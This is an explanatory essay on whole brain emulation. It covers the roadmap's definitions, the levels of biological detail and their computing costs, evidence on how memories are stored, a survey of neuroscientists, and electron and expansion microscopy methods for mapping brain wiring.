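# Whole brain emulation: how it would work, and whether it would speed up scientific progress

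## What whole brain emulation is, and the case that it would speed up science

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a particular person's mind into a computer. Engineers would scan one brain in fine detail, work out from the scan how its nerve cells connect and how each responds to its neighbours, and run a software model of the whole brain. A good enough model would behave as the original person would have, with her memories, skills and ability to keep learning. Science fiction and much of the older writing call this "mind uploading", and the resulting person an "upload".

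Nobody has emulated the brain of a human or any other mammal. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. Complete maps of a nervous system at the scale of single synapses (the contacts between nerve cells) exist only for small animals such as the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. The idea still attracts attention because an emulated person might think faster than people with biological brains, and a laboratory might run a thousand copies of her. Advocates conclude that science would speed up.

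### Emulation and simulation

The usual definition comes from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute written as a roadmap. Sandberg and Bostrom borrowed the word "emulation" from computing, where an emulator is a program that lets a modern laptop run software written for an older machine. It reproduces the old machine's processor, memory, and input and output, but not the voltages in its transistors, because the software doesn't depend on them. A brain emulator would likewise reproduce everything that matters to how the brain's state changes and leave out the rest.

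A simulation, in their usage, matches outward results or captures only some of a system's properties. An emulation is a one-to-one model of the internal causal workings, at some chosen level of detail. They also put this in symbols. Let x be the state of a system, I its inputs and O its outputs, with

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t)).

The rule f determines how the system's state changes from one moment to the next, and g turns that state into behaviour. A second system, with its own rules F and G, simulates the first if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first if F is also the same rule as f, apart from a relabelling of the states. Two models could therefore pass the same tests when only one is an emulation. In situations that nobody tested, which make up most of research, the emulation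 should still behave correctly because its internal rule is right, but there is no particular reason to expect the other model to.

Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge that the strict definition sets too high a standard. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so a tiny error in the starting state of a brain model would probably grow until the copy and the original did different things. But real brains are noisy, and the same brain would not do exactly the same thing twice either. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the emulation does something the original might have done.

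Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish a brain emulation from a mind emulation, which is accurate enough to produce the effects of having a mind, and from a person emulation, which reproduces one particular mind. They also use "person emulation" for a model that can fill a social role, for example by performing every task of some human job. The argument about science relies on this second meaning. An emulated chemist can help chemistry if she has the specialist knowledge of one trained individual and can learn more, whether or not she has experiences or is the same person as the woman whose brain was scanned. Sandberg and Bostrom think that success up to the level of filling a job requires no strong metaphysical assumptions.

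### The parts of a brain

A human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, the nerve cells that carry its signals. A neuron adds up the signals arriving from other cells, and when the total raises its voltage past a threshold, it sends out a spike, an electrical pulse lasting about a thousandth of a second. The spike travels along the cell's output fibre to its synapses, the connections to other cells. There it usually releases a chemical that makes the next cell more or less likely to spike. The strength of a synapse is the size of this effect.

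The brain has on the order of 100 trillion synapses, though one recent estimate is 170 trillion, so the average neuron has roughly 1,000 to 2,000. A map of all the neurons and the synapses between them is called a connectome.

Synapses strengthen or weaken with activity, new ones form and old ones disappear, and neuroscientists generally think long-term memory is stored largely in these changes. The biological rules that govern the changes are the brain's learning rules. Chemicals called neuromodulators spread beyond individual synapses and alter how whole populations of neurons respond. To work as a researcher, an emulation needs the wiring, the strengths of the synapses and the rules by which those strengths change.

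### Chatbots and digital twins

A language model trained on someone's letters and diaries can already imitate that person's style. Zanichelli and colleagues use it as their example of a simulation. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text, so it does well on questions close to what the diarist wrote about and is likely to fail further away. Ask it about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, and it will probably invent something plausible. An emulation would draw on the memory trace itself, or report that it had none. (People also misremember, of course. A faithful emulation would get things wrong in the way the original did.)

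More recording would help less than one might hope. Sandberg and Bostrom count at least 10^14 synaptic strengths in a brain, spread over 10^22 possible connections between neurons, compared with fewer than 2 × 10^14 bits in a recording of a whole lifetime. Specifying which 10^14 of the 10^22 possible connections exist takes about 28 bits per connection, or some 3 × 10^15 bits. That is about fourteen times the size of the recording, without including the strengths themselves. Real wiring follows regular patterns, so the true requirement is lower, perhaps much lower, and the count does not rule out a very good imitation. But the recording holds only the person's inputs and outputs, and a great many different brains would be consistent with it.

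"Digital twins" of the human brain fall short for another reason. The term usually means a model of how large brain regions influence one another, which researchers adjust until its output matches recordings from one patient. The recordings come from functional MRI, which tracks blood flow, or EEG, which measures electrical activity at the scalp. Zanichelli and colleagues cover both methods only briefly because neither can resolve single neurons or single spikes. Such a twin might help a surgeon plan an operation, but it doesn't contain any of the patient's knowledge.

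### Copying without understanding

Neuroscientists do not know how a brain produces a thought, but the central hypothesis of Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap is that people could build a working copy of a brain without knowing this. On their account, the builders need a database of the brain's parts and connections, plus the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. For example, if brain-wide rhythms matter for thinking, and they arise from the properties of neurons and their connections, then a correct model of the neurons will produce the rhythms even if nobody understands what they are for.

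The economist Robin Hanson had made the same point in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), where he compares uploading to "porting" a program, which means moving it to a new kind of machine. A programmer can port software without knowing how it works, as long as she understands the language it was written in. For a brain, that language is the behaviour of synapses and cells. So under this hypothesis, researchers would still need to understand the brain's parts, but not how the brain works as a whole.

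Sandberg and Bostrom concede that builders would still need some understanding of brain function, to recognise which data matter and to test whether a model works. Hanson expected that early, slightly inadequate models would probably go mad because they got some detail wrong, such as how hormones regulate emotion. Finding the cause of such a fault would require a good deal of knowledge about the brain above the level of the single cell.

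The roadmap lists several assumptions that the hypothesis depends on. One is computability, meaning that an ordinary computer can in principle calculate everything the brain does, except perhaps parts that don't affect behaviour. Sandberg and Bostrom add that even if this is true, people might not be able to build a machine that could do the calculation. They assume separately that such a machine is feasible. They also assume that scientists can understand the brain's components well enough to model them, and that the model needs to include only the brain and some of the body.

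The assumption most specific to emulation is scale separation, which means that a brain can be simulated without modelling detail below some level. A physicist can predict how a laser's beam grows and fades without following each atom, because the large-scale behaviour hardly depends on the small-scale details. Predicting turbulent water, by contrast, requires computing the small eddies as well as the large ones. If brains are like the laser, the modeller can safely simplify below some level, perhaps that of synapses or of chemical concentrations, though where that level lies is a question for biology. If brains are like turbulent water at every scale, emulation is infeasible, as Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge.

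### How the idea developed

Speculation of this kind goes back at least to 1929, when J. D. Bernal imagined artificial parts gradually replacing brain cells. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel *The City and the Stars* (1956), minds are stored in a city's central computer. George Martin, a researcher on ageing, made the first proposal that resembles the modern one in 1971. *First mind uploading proposal, 1971* (Prisco, 2010) reprints the key passage, in which Martin supposes that future techniques will read out the information in frozen brains and transfer it to computers that run far faster than neurons. Martin was writing about immortality, but he already expected the resulting minds to contribute to culture "at rates far exceeding anything now imaginable."

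The roboticist Hans Moravec described a procedure in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1979). A robot surgeon models a clump of about 100 neurons, connects the model to the surrounding tissue, and lets the conscious patient switch between the clump and the model with a button until satisfied that nothing has changed. The surgeon then removes the clump and starts on the next. When the whole brain is running in the machine, someone turns the speed control from "slow" to "fast", and the patient thinks a thousand times faster. Moravec also described making backups and copies, even a thousand copies if one wanted them. His 1988 book *Mind Children* reached a wider public. Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec* summarises the book's forecast that machines would equal human intellects by 2040. In 1989, Ralph Merkle wrote what Sandberg and Bostrom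 regard as the first careful technical analysis, and he thought a complete map of the human brain's cellular wiring was only a few decades away.

In a 1994 essay, Hanson worked out how copyable workers would affect wages and population. In May 2007 the Future of Humanity Institute brought neuroscientists, microscopists and computing experts to Oxford for a two-day meeting. The meeting deliberately excluded social and philosophical questions, and the roadmap followed in 2008. Hanson developed his scenario into *The Age of Em*, a book about emulated people, or "ems", which appeared in 2016. While he was still writing it, io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* explained the word "ems" to its readers. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) discussed the book that May. The 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues adopts the roadmap's definitions and updates its technical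 evidence.

### The argument for faster science

Martin, Moravec and Hanson each supplied parts of the argument that emulation would speed up discovery. The combined argument has five premises. The first and fourth are essential. The second and third can partly substitute for each other, since many copies at human speed and a few very fast ones both add research time. If both premises hold, their effects multiply, so a thousand copies, each thinking ten times faster than a person, would do 10,000 researcher-years of thinking every calendar year. The fifth premise is that emulated researchers would still be needed by the time they exist.

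1. Engineers can emulate a human brain. For this to be true, the scan must capture whatever makes one trained mind different from another, the modellers must get the local rules right, and some affordable computer must be able to run the result. The emulation must also keep learning, because a researcher who cannot form new memories is of little use. And it needs some contact with the world, though Hanson thought that crude eyes and fingers would be enough for work such as mathematics.

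2. An emulation can run faster than a brain. Here the measure is the speed-up factor, the number of seconds of brain activity that the computer works through in one second of clock time. The hardware has to calculate each step, and pass signals between all its processors, in less time than neurons take to do the same, and it has to do so at a price that someone will pay.

3. Owners of emulations can copy them cheaply. Copying the file is the easy part. Each running copy also needs its own hardware, so the premise requires that hardware and electricity for one more copy cost less than the work is worth. Hanson stresses what a copy saves: nobody has to raise her or train her, and she can start at once. The original, and the law, would also have to allow it.

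4. More researchers, thinking faster, make discoveries faster. This holds to the extent that the supply of thought is what limits research. It holds less well if projects mostly wait for experiments, equipment or clinical trials, which run at their own pace, or if each new discovery takes more effort than the last. It also requires that a thousand copies of one person not all have the same ideas. Hanson relied on the view that knowledge grows faster in larger populations, though he conceded that large families of copies might do poorly in trades that prize creativity.

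5. Emulation arrives before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning designed AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Hanson's reason for expecting this was that designing a mind from scratch might prove one of the hardest tasks people ever attempt, so that computers as powerful as a brain would exist well before anyone knew how to program them to think. For the premise to hold, scanning and modelling must reach human scale while designed systems still cannot do a researcher's job. If AGI comes first and is cheap to run, it can fill the research posts that the argument reserves for emulations.

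## How much biological detail an emulation must copy

A computer emulator can ignore the voltages in the chip it emulates because each circuit in that chip treats any voltage below one threshold as a 0 and any voltage above another as a 1, then sends on a clean signal, so small errors don't accumulate. Engineers designed this separation between the chip's computation and its physical details. Whether the brain, which nobody designed, has a similar separation determines how much a scanner must record and how much a computer must calculate.

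An emulation may not need to copy a neuron's voltage exactly. A neuron either fires or doesn't, and one spike looks much like the next, so a slightly different voltage beforehand often makes no difference later. Synapses are harder to simplify because their strengths vary by degrees and drift over time. Small events can also have large effects. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment in which stimulating a single neuron influenced a sensory decision. They still think a simple rule for a synapse's effect on signals might replace the chemistry inside it. They think it less likely that a modeller could treat small columns of brain tissue as units and leave out the neurons.

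### From networks to molecules

John Fiala introduced a scale of levels of detail at the 2007 Oxford workshop, and Sandberg and Bostrom adapted it for their roadmap. From level 3 down, each level includes everything in the level above it and adds more detail. The computing figures below are Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimates for a human brain running at normal speed.

| Level | What the model records | What it leaves out | FLOP/s (2008) |
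|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2. Modules and regions | The brain's large functional parts and the links between them | Neurons | No estimate |
| 3. Populations | Average activity of groups of neurons | Single spikes and their timing | 10^15 |
| 4. Spiking network | Every neuron's spikes, every synapse and its current strength | Ion channels, currents along the branches, most chemistry | 10^18 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Voltages, currents and ion channels in each small piece of a neuron | Most of the cell's chemistry | 10^22 |
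| 6. Metabolites | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | Proteins and gene activity | 10^25 |
| 7. Proteins | Protein concentrations and gene activity | How proteins join together | 10^26 |
| 8–9. Protein complexes | How proteins join, and at level 9 where they sit in the cell | Single molecules | 10^27 to 10^30 |
| 10. Single molecules | The position and motion of every molecule | Quantum effects | 10^43 |
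| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions within and between molecules | Nothing known to matter | No estimate |

Level 5 takes more computation than level 4 mostly because it models the shape of neurons. A typical level 4 model treats a neuron as a single point that adds up its inputs and fires. A level 5 model divides the neuron's branches into thousands of short compartments and calculates the current flowing between them, because branches can combine signals in ways a single point cannot. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that this takes 10^22 operations per second, based on 10^15 compartments, 10,000 time steps per second and 1,000 operations per compartment at each step.

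More detailed models also need shorter time steps. Some synapses strengthen or weaken depending on which of two spikes came first, with a precision of 5 milliseconds, so a spiking model needs steps of about a millisecond. Ion channels, the pores that let charge into the cell, open in about a tenth of a millisecond, so a model that includes them needs even shorter steps.

Sandberg and Bostrom call their figures order-of-magnitude estimates and "quite debatable", and one of them looks inconsistent. For level 4 they list a total of 10^18 operations per second, but their inputs of 10^15 connections, 10 operations each and 1,000 steps per second multiply to 10^19. Using 10^14 synapses, which is closer to the usual count today, would give 10^18. Zanichelli and colleagues find that memory and the links between processors now limit models the size of mammal brains more than raw speed does, so speed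 may not be the main constraint.

A level 1 model would need a theory of what every part of the brain computes, which nobody has. At level 10 the mechanics are well understood, but the computer needed to run the model is out of reach. In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants put the necessary level somewhere from 4 to 6, a range over which the computing required grows by a factor of ten million. Two were more hopeful about coarser models, and two thought the first emulations might need some elements from level 8 or 9, because their builders would not yet know what they could leave out. Fiala thought an emulation would need at least level 4 to capture what distinguishes one brain from another, but probably level 6 or finer to reproduce everything ion channels and internal chemistry contribute.

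There is also a case for coarser models. In BrainFacts' *Uploading the Brain*, the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste argues that the critical level is groups of neurons working together, and he compares their joint activity to the picture on a television. But this doesn't make level 3 sufficient, because even if the picture belongs to the whole screen, copying it would still require the pixels.

### Chaos and noise

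If brain activity is chaotic, measuring a brain more precisely would make an emulation match it for only slightly longer. Suppose, for illustration, that an error in the model doubles every tenth of a second. An initial error of one part in a million would grow as large as the state itself after about 20 doublings, or two seconds. A scan a thousand times more precise would delay this by only one second, so no realistic scanner could keep the copy and the original doing the same things for a whole afternoon.

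A weather model started from slightly wrong measurements will put a storm on the wrong day, but it can still produce about the right number of storms in the right season. An emulated chemist would likewise need to solve the problems the original could usually solve and make the same sorts of mistakes, even if she chose different words on a given day.

Noise also limits how exact the arithmetic must be. Sandberg and Bostrom note that electrical recordings from brain tissue commonly show fluctuations of about a millivolt over a background noise of tens of microvolts. Ten binary digits can divide a millivolt into about a thousand steps of one microvolt each, well below that background. So the fact that brains are analogue and computers digital is not much of an obstacle. Nor is randomness, since a program can add pseudorandom noise of the right size. (Sandberg and Bostrom rate quantum computation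 in the brain very unlikely to matter, partly because quantum states there should decay about ten orders of magnitude faster than neurons work.)

Because the brain is noisy, an emulation can tolerate errors in individual events as long as it gets their probabilities right. But consistent errors do not average out. If the model made every inhibitory synapse 10 per cent too weak, the emulation might have seizures.

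### The case for wiring and synaptic strengths

An emulation may need details that researchers do not have to measure in the person being copied. If all cells of one type have the same ion channels, researchers can measure the channels once, in any brain, and use the results for every cell of that type. The scan has to capture only the details that differ between individuals and cannot be inferred from other details. Optimists think these are mostly the wiring and the strengths of the synapses.

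In deep hypothermic circulatory arrest, surgeons cool a patient and stop the blood flow, and electrical activity in the brain can cease. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) points out that patients can still recall long-term memories afterwards. It also describes experiments with drugs that stop cells from making new proteins. Such a drug disrupts a memory if the animal receives it during or shortly after training, but has no effect on recall six or more days later. Long-term memory therefore seems to depend on something lasting that neither constant brain activity nor continuous protein production has to maintain. Whatever a person was holding in mind during the scan would probably be lost, so the emulation might wake with no memory of the period just before the scan.

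More extreme cooling provides similar evidence. NeuroBriefs (2026) describes how Alexander German's team cooled slices of mouse hippocampus, a region important for memory, to −196 °C without forming ice and stored them for up to seven days. After rewarming, the neurons signalled again and their synapses could still strengthen. However, the experiment tested the slices' capacity to store something new, and researchers cannot show that a slice of tissue remembers anything.

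Other experiments link memories to particular cells and synapses. Researchers have made mice recall a specific memory by stimulating the neurons that were active when it formed, and have erased memories by removing particular synapses. A 2016 review concluded that there was "a clear consensus" that memories reside in specific groups of synapses.

The cooling evidence rules out the idea that long-term memory exists only as ongoing brain activity, but it doesn't establish that a wiring diagram is enough to capture memory. Receptors, other proteins and the chemical marks that regulate genes can also survive an hour in which the brain is cold and inactive, and a wiring diagram contains none of them.

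### The case for more detail

Kenneth Miller, a theoretical neuroscientist at Columbia University, argued in the *New York Times* in 2015 that a map of connections "falls far short of the goal of reconstructing a mind" (quoted in Slashdot's *Will You Ever Be Able To Upload Your Brain?*). Hot Air's *Will you ever be able to upload your brain?* (2015) quotes a longer passage that gives his reasons. How a neuron's receiving branches respond depends on their molecular composition as well as their shape, and all these parts keep adapting to what happens to them. A connectome might give the average strength of a connection, but the actual strength changes with time. Chemicals from the brainstem also act on whole regions, affecting whether a person is alert or asleep. Miller saw no reason in principle why emulation could never happen, but he thought it might take thousands or even millions of years.

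The 2008 roadmap gives an example of why copying the wiring alone may not be enough. Many synapses are "silent", meaning that they lack a common type of receptor and so pass on little or nothing until stimulation activates them. They look like any other synapse in electron microscope images, so a model built from those images would contain connections that were not working in the original brain.

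Sandberg and Bostrom also counted more than 200 known neuromodulators and thought an emulation would very likely need some that nobody had yet discovered. They thought it might also need glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, which can excite or inhibit nearby neurons. They did not know whether it would have to model the changes in gene activity that long-term changes in synapses require.

The Brain Preservation Foundation, which promotes research on preserving brains, replies to Miller in *Why Brain Emulation is Coming Sooner Than Many Think*. The foundation argues that the brain is too noisy to depend on individual molecules, and that future models can include changing synapses and chemical washes if they turn out to matter. The first argument is good against level 10. It is much weaker against levels 6 and 7, where a model tracks concentrations, because a cell with a thousand noisy receptors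 can average out the noise and still behave differently from a cell with two thousand. The second argument is fair, but researchers would still have to discover the rules by which synapses change, which is itself a modelling problem, and measure whatever differs from person to person.

Extra chemistry may need less computing than the table shows. The estimates for levels 6 to 8 are based on updating every substance 10,000 times a second. Gene activity changes over minutes to hours, and updating it once a minute would take 600,000 times fewer steps. Getting the data on these slow processes is likely to be harder than simulating them.

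### What neuroscientists believe

Between August and October 2024 Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 neuroscientists. Of these, 33 had published on the physical traces of memory, and the other 279 came from the author lists of a conference on computational neuroscience. The survey asked them to imagine an animal's brain preserved under ideal conditions by aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, which fixes the tissue chemically before cooling it. Respondents then gave probabilities:

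- that the preserved brain would hold enough information to decode at least some long-term memories: median 41%
- that researchers could in theory build an emulation with the animal's long-term memory behaviour, using its structure plus activity recordings from other members of the species: median 40%
- that they could do so if they also had detailed recordings from the cells of the same animal: median 62%

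The answers behind the first median clustered around 10% and around 75%, so relatively few people gave an answer near it. The memory specialists were more doubtful than the others, with a median of 30% against 50%, but there were so few of them that the difference could be due to chance.

In the survey, 70.5% of respondents agreed that long-term memories consist primarily of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths, rather than molecular details. Yet a majority also thought that reading a memory out of a preserved brain would require measuring the types and locations of at least some individual biomolecules. Both answers can be right if those measurements are needed to determine a synapse's strength. In that case, a map showing only which cells touch would be too little, even if memory is synaptic.

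The rise from 40% to 62% suggests that respondents thought structure leaves out something individual about how cells behave. But the survey measures opinion, only 12% of the specialists and 7% of the conference group responded, and the questions assumed perfect preservation. Emulating an animal's memory behaviour would also be far easier than emulating a working scientist, which the median respondent expected around 2125.

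### Mice that lost half their synapses

*Artificial hibernation reveals synaptic engram architecture associated with memory retention* (Lin, Takahashi-Nakazato, Tsutsumi and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct test of what memories need. The researchers taught mice to associate a particular setting with a mild shock, and taught mice to find sugar pellets in a maze. They then activated a set of neurons to keep the mice in a hibernation-like state for two days. Within 24 hours, more than half the synapses in the hippocampus disappeared, according to Live Science's *Memory may not work how we thought*, and firing rates fell by roughly 70%, according to WPI-IIIS's *Artificial hibernation reveals secrets of long-term memory* (2026).

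Afterwards the mice still froze in the setting where they had received the shock, and they found the sugar as easily as before. Neurons in the hippocampus that represent places had also kept their patterns. Large synapses had vanished as readily as small ones, which is surprising if memories persist because certain synapses have grown big and strong. The synapses that survived tended either to share a single output terminal that contacts several receiving points, or to sit in clusters of neighbouring synapses that belonged to the same memory. *Synaptic architecture of a memory engram in the mouse hippocampus* (2025) had already found that neurons active during learning expand their connections through these shared terminals.

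This is partly encouraging for emulation, because a memory can evidently survive a great deal of damage to the wiring. But it doesn't mean a scanner could miss half the synapses, because hibernation spared a particular subset, whereas a scanner would miss useful and useless synapses alike.

The mice took their memory tests after waking, when lost synapses could have regrown. In earlier work that Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues cite, the small bumps on which many synapses sit disappeared from hippocampal neurons in the cold and returned to the same places when the neurons were rewarmed. If something similar happened here, the information that guided the regrowth might have been in the surviving clusters, which a wiring scan would record, or in molecules left at the old sites, which the scan might miss. So we can't tell from the experiment which of the roadmap's levels is enough.

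It also does not prove that the clusters hold the memory. Lin and colleagues compared the hibernating mice with mice kept under long anaesthesia and given a drug that stops synapses from strengthening. Those mice also lost many synapses, and they lost both the clusters and the memories. But the drug or the anaesthetic could have damaged memory in some other way. Kazumasa Tanaka, who helped lead the work, told Live Science that the team hopes to manipulate the clusters directly. The results also concern two fairly new memories in one brain region, so they are weak evidence about how the brain stores, for example, a chemist's years of training.

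### Finding the level by experiment

Biologists have known for decades how the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* are wired, but no one has emulated the worm. A researcher quoted by the McGovern Institute at MIT concludes that a wiring diagram alone does not contain enough information. Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation, objects in *Ken Hayworth’s personal response to MIT Technology Review article* that failure so far does not make the task impossible. Both can be right, because the wiring and current knowledge of the worm's cells have not been enough, but the missing facts might be the same in every worm, in which case researchers could measure them once and reuse them.

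Zanichelli and colleagues recommend a "detail-first" strategy for finding out how much detail an emulation needs, starting with worms, larval zebrafish and fruit flies. Researchers would record an animal's neural activity while it behaves, then preserve the same animal and map its wiring and molecules. They could then build the most detailed model possible and remove its features one at a time. Sandberg and Bostrom had proposed a similar "gold standard" model, to test how far a simpler model could depart from it before the difference became noticeable. The simplified models would have to predict recordings that the modellers had not used, as well as the effects of switching particular neurons on or off. Passive recordings are often not enough, because many different settings of a model can fit them equally well.

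The same method could show which details must be measured in each animal and which can be filled in with averages. Researchers could replace one animal's measured receptor levels with the average for each cell type and see whether the emulation's predictions got worse. If they did not, scans of individual animals would not need to measure receptor levels. To test memory, researchers could train two fish differently, scan both, and check whether each emulation shows the behavior its fish learned.

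Nobody yet has the data to test properly how much detail an emulation needs. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no method can record every spike from more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal, and that few datasets combine wiring and activity from one individual. Those that do often lack molecular labels. Researchers would also have to repeat the tests in mammals, because the detail needed to emulate a swimming fish may not be enough to emulate a person doing chemistry.

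## Scanning a brain and tracing its wiring

To emulate a particular brain at the level of a spiking network, or any finer level, researchers need to know which of its neurons connect to which. That takes very sharp images. The thinnest axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, are about 50 nanometres wide, roughly a thousandth of the width of a human hair, and some axons run from the top of the brain to the lower spine. The gap between two neurons at a synapse is 20 to 30 nanometres across. Zanichelli and colleagues report that connectome researchers usually ask for voxels (the three-dimensional pixels of a scan) 10 to 20 nanometres on a side. At 10 nanometres, a human brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres contains 1.2 × 10^21 voxels.

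### From a brain to a wiring diagram

Scanning starts with chemical fixation. Technicians pump a fixative through the blood vessels, which kills the cells and links the brain's proteins together, so the tissue becomes firm and keeps its shape. If a blocked vessel keeps the fixative from reaching some region, the cells there begin to break down, and no later step can recover their wiring.

Next the technicians cut the brain into slabs that chemicals can soak through and machines can hold. Slabs about a millimetre thick are routine for small brains, but smooth cuts get harder as the brain gets bigger. For electron microscopy, each slab then needs staining, because unstained tissue shows little contrast. Heavy metals such as osmium bind to cell membranes and make the outlines of cells visible. If the stain is patchy, the outlines fade in the pale areas and nobody can follow a fibre through them.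 *The Mind of a Mouse*, a proposal to map a whole mouse brain, lists uniform staining of nearly a cubic centimetre of tissue among the main technical hurdles.

For many electron microscopes, the tissue must be cut again, into sections 30 to 100 nanometres thick. A brain 150 millimetres long would yield five million 30-nanometre sections from end to end. Each lost section leaves a gap in every axon that crossed it, and missing sections are a leading cause of errors that people must later fix by hand.

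The microscope turns the stained tissue into a stack of images. Some instruments photograph sections laid out on a wafer, so an operator can retake a bad image. Others photograph the surface of the block, shave or burn off a thin layer, and photograph the new surface. With these instruments, a blurred image can't be retaken once the layer it shows has been destroyed.

A program then aligns each image with its neighbours and corrects for warping to produce a single three-dimensional volume. An error wider than an axon can line up one cell's fibre with the fibre next to it. Zanichelli and colleagues call misalignment a dominant cause of tracing errors, although the best methods have in some cases reduced it to 0.06 per cent of image pairs.

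Tracing software groups the voxels in the aligned volume by cell to produce the shape of each neuron. It can make two kinds of error. A split breaks one neuron into pieces, so the part beyond the break is no longer linked to its cell. A merge joins two neurons into one, which gives the model connections that the brain never had. Even rare errors add up along an axon. One millimetre of axon crosses 50,000 images at a spacing of 20 nanometres. If the software followed the axon correctly from each image to the next 99.99 per cent of the time, it would trace the whole millimetre without an error only 0.7 per cent of the time.

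Another program looks for synapses and records which cell is on each side, turning the shapes into a list of connections. Missing a few synapses at random would probably do little harm, but missing most of one kind could ruin the result. Inhibitory synapses are more likely to be missed than excitatory ones because they look less distinct.

In the last step, proofreaders inspect the traced neurons on a screen, join pieces that belong to the same neuron and separate pieces that don't. The result is a connectome. Proofreaders can only correct errors they can see in the images, so they can't repair a region where the tissue was damaged or the stain failed.

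### Why the brain has to be dead

All the methods that can map synapses across a large volume work on dead tissue. Electrons penetrate tissue so little that an electron microscope can image only a very thin section or a freshly exposed surface. Light goes further, but an ordinary light microscope blurs together objects less than about 250 nanometres apart, which is five times the width of the thinnest axons. Some techniques get round that limit in living tissue. *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue* (Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues, 2025) describes one called LIONESS, which fills the spaces between cells with dye so that the cells show up as shadows. LIONESS has not traced fibres accurately enough to map circuits, and light scatters too much for such a method to work deep inside an intact brain.

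X-rays can pass through several millimetres of tissue, and some laboratories have used them to image individual synapses. But finer detail requires a higher dose of radiation, which damages the tissue and limits how sharp the image can be, even when the tissue is dead. Functional MRI is safe for living people, but it can't resolve even single neurons.

Synapses can change within minutes, so a months-long scan of a living brain would combine one region as it was in January with another as it was in June. Fixation stops these changes, so the scan can take as long as necessary.

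So engineers get one attempt at each brain. If they discover afterwards that the emulation needed data on a protein they hadn't labelled, they can't scan the same brain again. They would therefore want to test the whole process on many animals, and check the finished emulations, before trying it on a human.

### Electron microscopes and swollen tissue

Electron microscopy has produced nearly all existing maps at the scale of synapses. The fastest instruments split their beam into 91 smaller beams that scan neighbouring patches at once. These instruments collect up to 3.6 billion voxels per second in short bursts, but Zanichelli and colleagues estimate an effective rate of 100 to 200 million per second after allowing for sample changes and downtime.

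Expansion microscopy enlarges tissue so that its details are visible under a light microscope. The version closest to matching electron microscopy is LICONN, which Tavakoli and colleagues published in May 2025. They perfuse a mouse with a fixative containing one gel ingredient, slice the brain, and attach its proteins to a gel that swells about fourfold in water. A second gel holds the enlarged tissue in place while a third swells it again, to about 16 times its original size in each direction. A dye that marks nearly all proteins then makes the cells visible. The microscope blurs details smaller than about 280 nanometres across and 730 nanometres in depth, which correspond to about 20 and 50 nanometres in the original brain.

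| | Electron microscopy | LICONN |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | A few nanometres within an image; 5 to 100 in depth, depending on the thickness of each layer | About 20 nanometres within an image, 50 in depth |
| Effective speed per machine | 100 to 200 million voxels per second | 17 million voxels per second |
| Molecular information | Very little | A few chosen proteins in each sample, and predictions of others |
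| Equipment | $0.5 million to $10 million per instrument | A standard confocal microscope |

A fast electron microscope images roughly five times as much brain in a year as LICONN does. The gap in voxels per year is larger, because each LICONN voxel covers about 2.4 times as much tissue as the electron microscope's 10-nanometre voxels.

Tavakoli and colleagues tested the images by asking two people to trace 37 stretches of axon without seeing a fluorescent marker that showed the correct path. They made one mistake in 0.88 millimetres of axon. Software traced a larger sample with an "edge accuracy" of 92.8 per cent, a measure of how much of the neurons' true paths it connected correctly, and proofreading raised this to 95.6 per cent. Most of the remaining mistakes involved spines, the tiny bumps on a neuron's receiving branches where many synapses sit. Software for detecting complete excitatory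 synapses scored 0.90 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed and false synapses. These are good results for a new method, and the tracing accuracy is comparable to that of electron microscopy. But the largest volume was about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre, and one error per millimetre would be far too many for an axon that runs for many centimetres.

LICONN's molecular labels may matter more than its speed. The method can show both the shape of a synapse and the position of chosen proteins in the same sample. Tavakoli and colleagues labelled several synaptic proteins, including one receptor, and trained software to predict two of them from shape alone. Silent synapses lack a particular receptor, so labelling that receptor could in principle identify them, which electron microscope images alone cannot do. LICONN can also show gap junctions, direct electrical contacts between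 cells that are hard to see in most electron microscope images. However, the protein Tavakoli and colleagues labelled marks junctions between supporting cells, not between neurons. When the tissue expands, some proteins lose the shape that antibodies recognise, so some useful labels may not work.

X-rays could be much faster than either method if they could resolve synapses across a whole brain. SYNAPSE, a group of X-ray facilities, has reached a speed of one cubic millimetre per minute. At that rate, scanning a human brain would take just over two years, but the 300-nanometre voxels are too large to resolve synapses. Expanding the tissue tenfold in each dimension would shrink the effective voxel to 30 nanometres, but the sample would have 1,000 times the volume and take about 2,300 years to scan at the same speed. *A First Step for Expansion X-Ray Microscopy* (2026) showed cell bodies in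 expanded tissue, but not synapses, using a laboratory X-ray source rather than a large facility.

### Tracing with fewer people

At the scale of a mammal's brain, proofreading has cost more than taking the pictures. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that proofreading the nearby axon branches of one mouse cortical neuron takes about 40 hours, or $400 at $10 an hour. These neurons are among the hardest to trace, so the average is lower, but a mouse has 70 million neurons to proofread.

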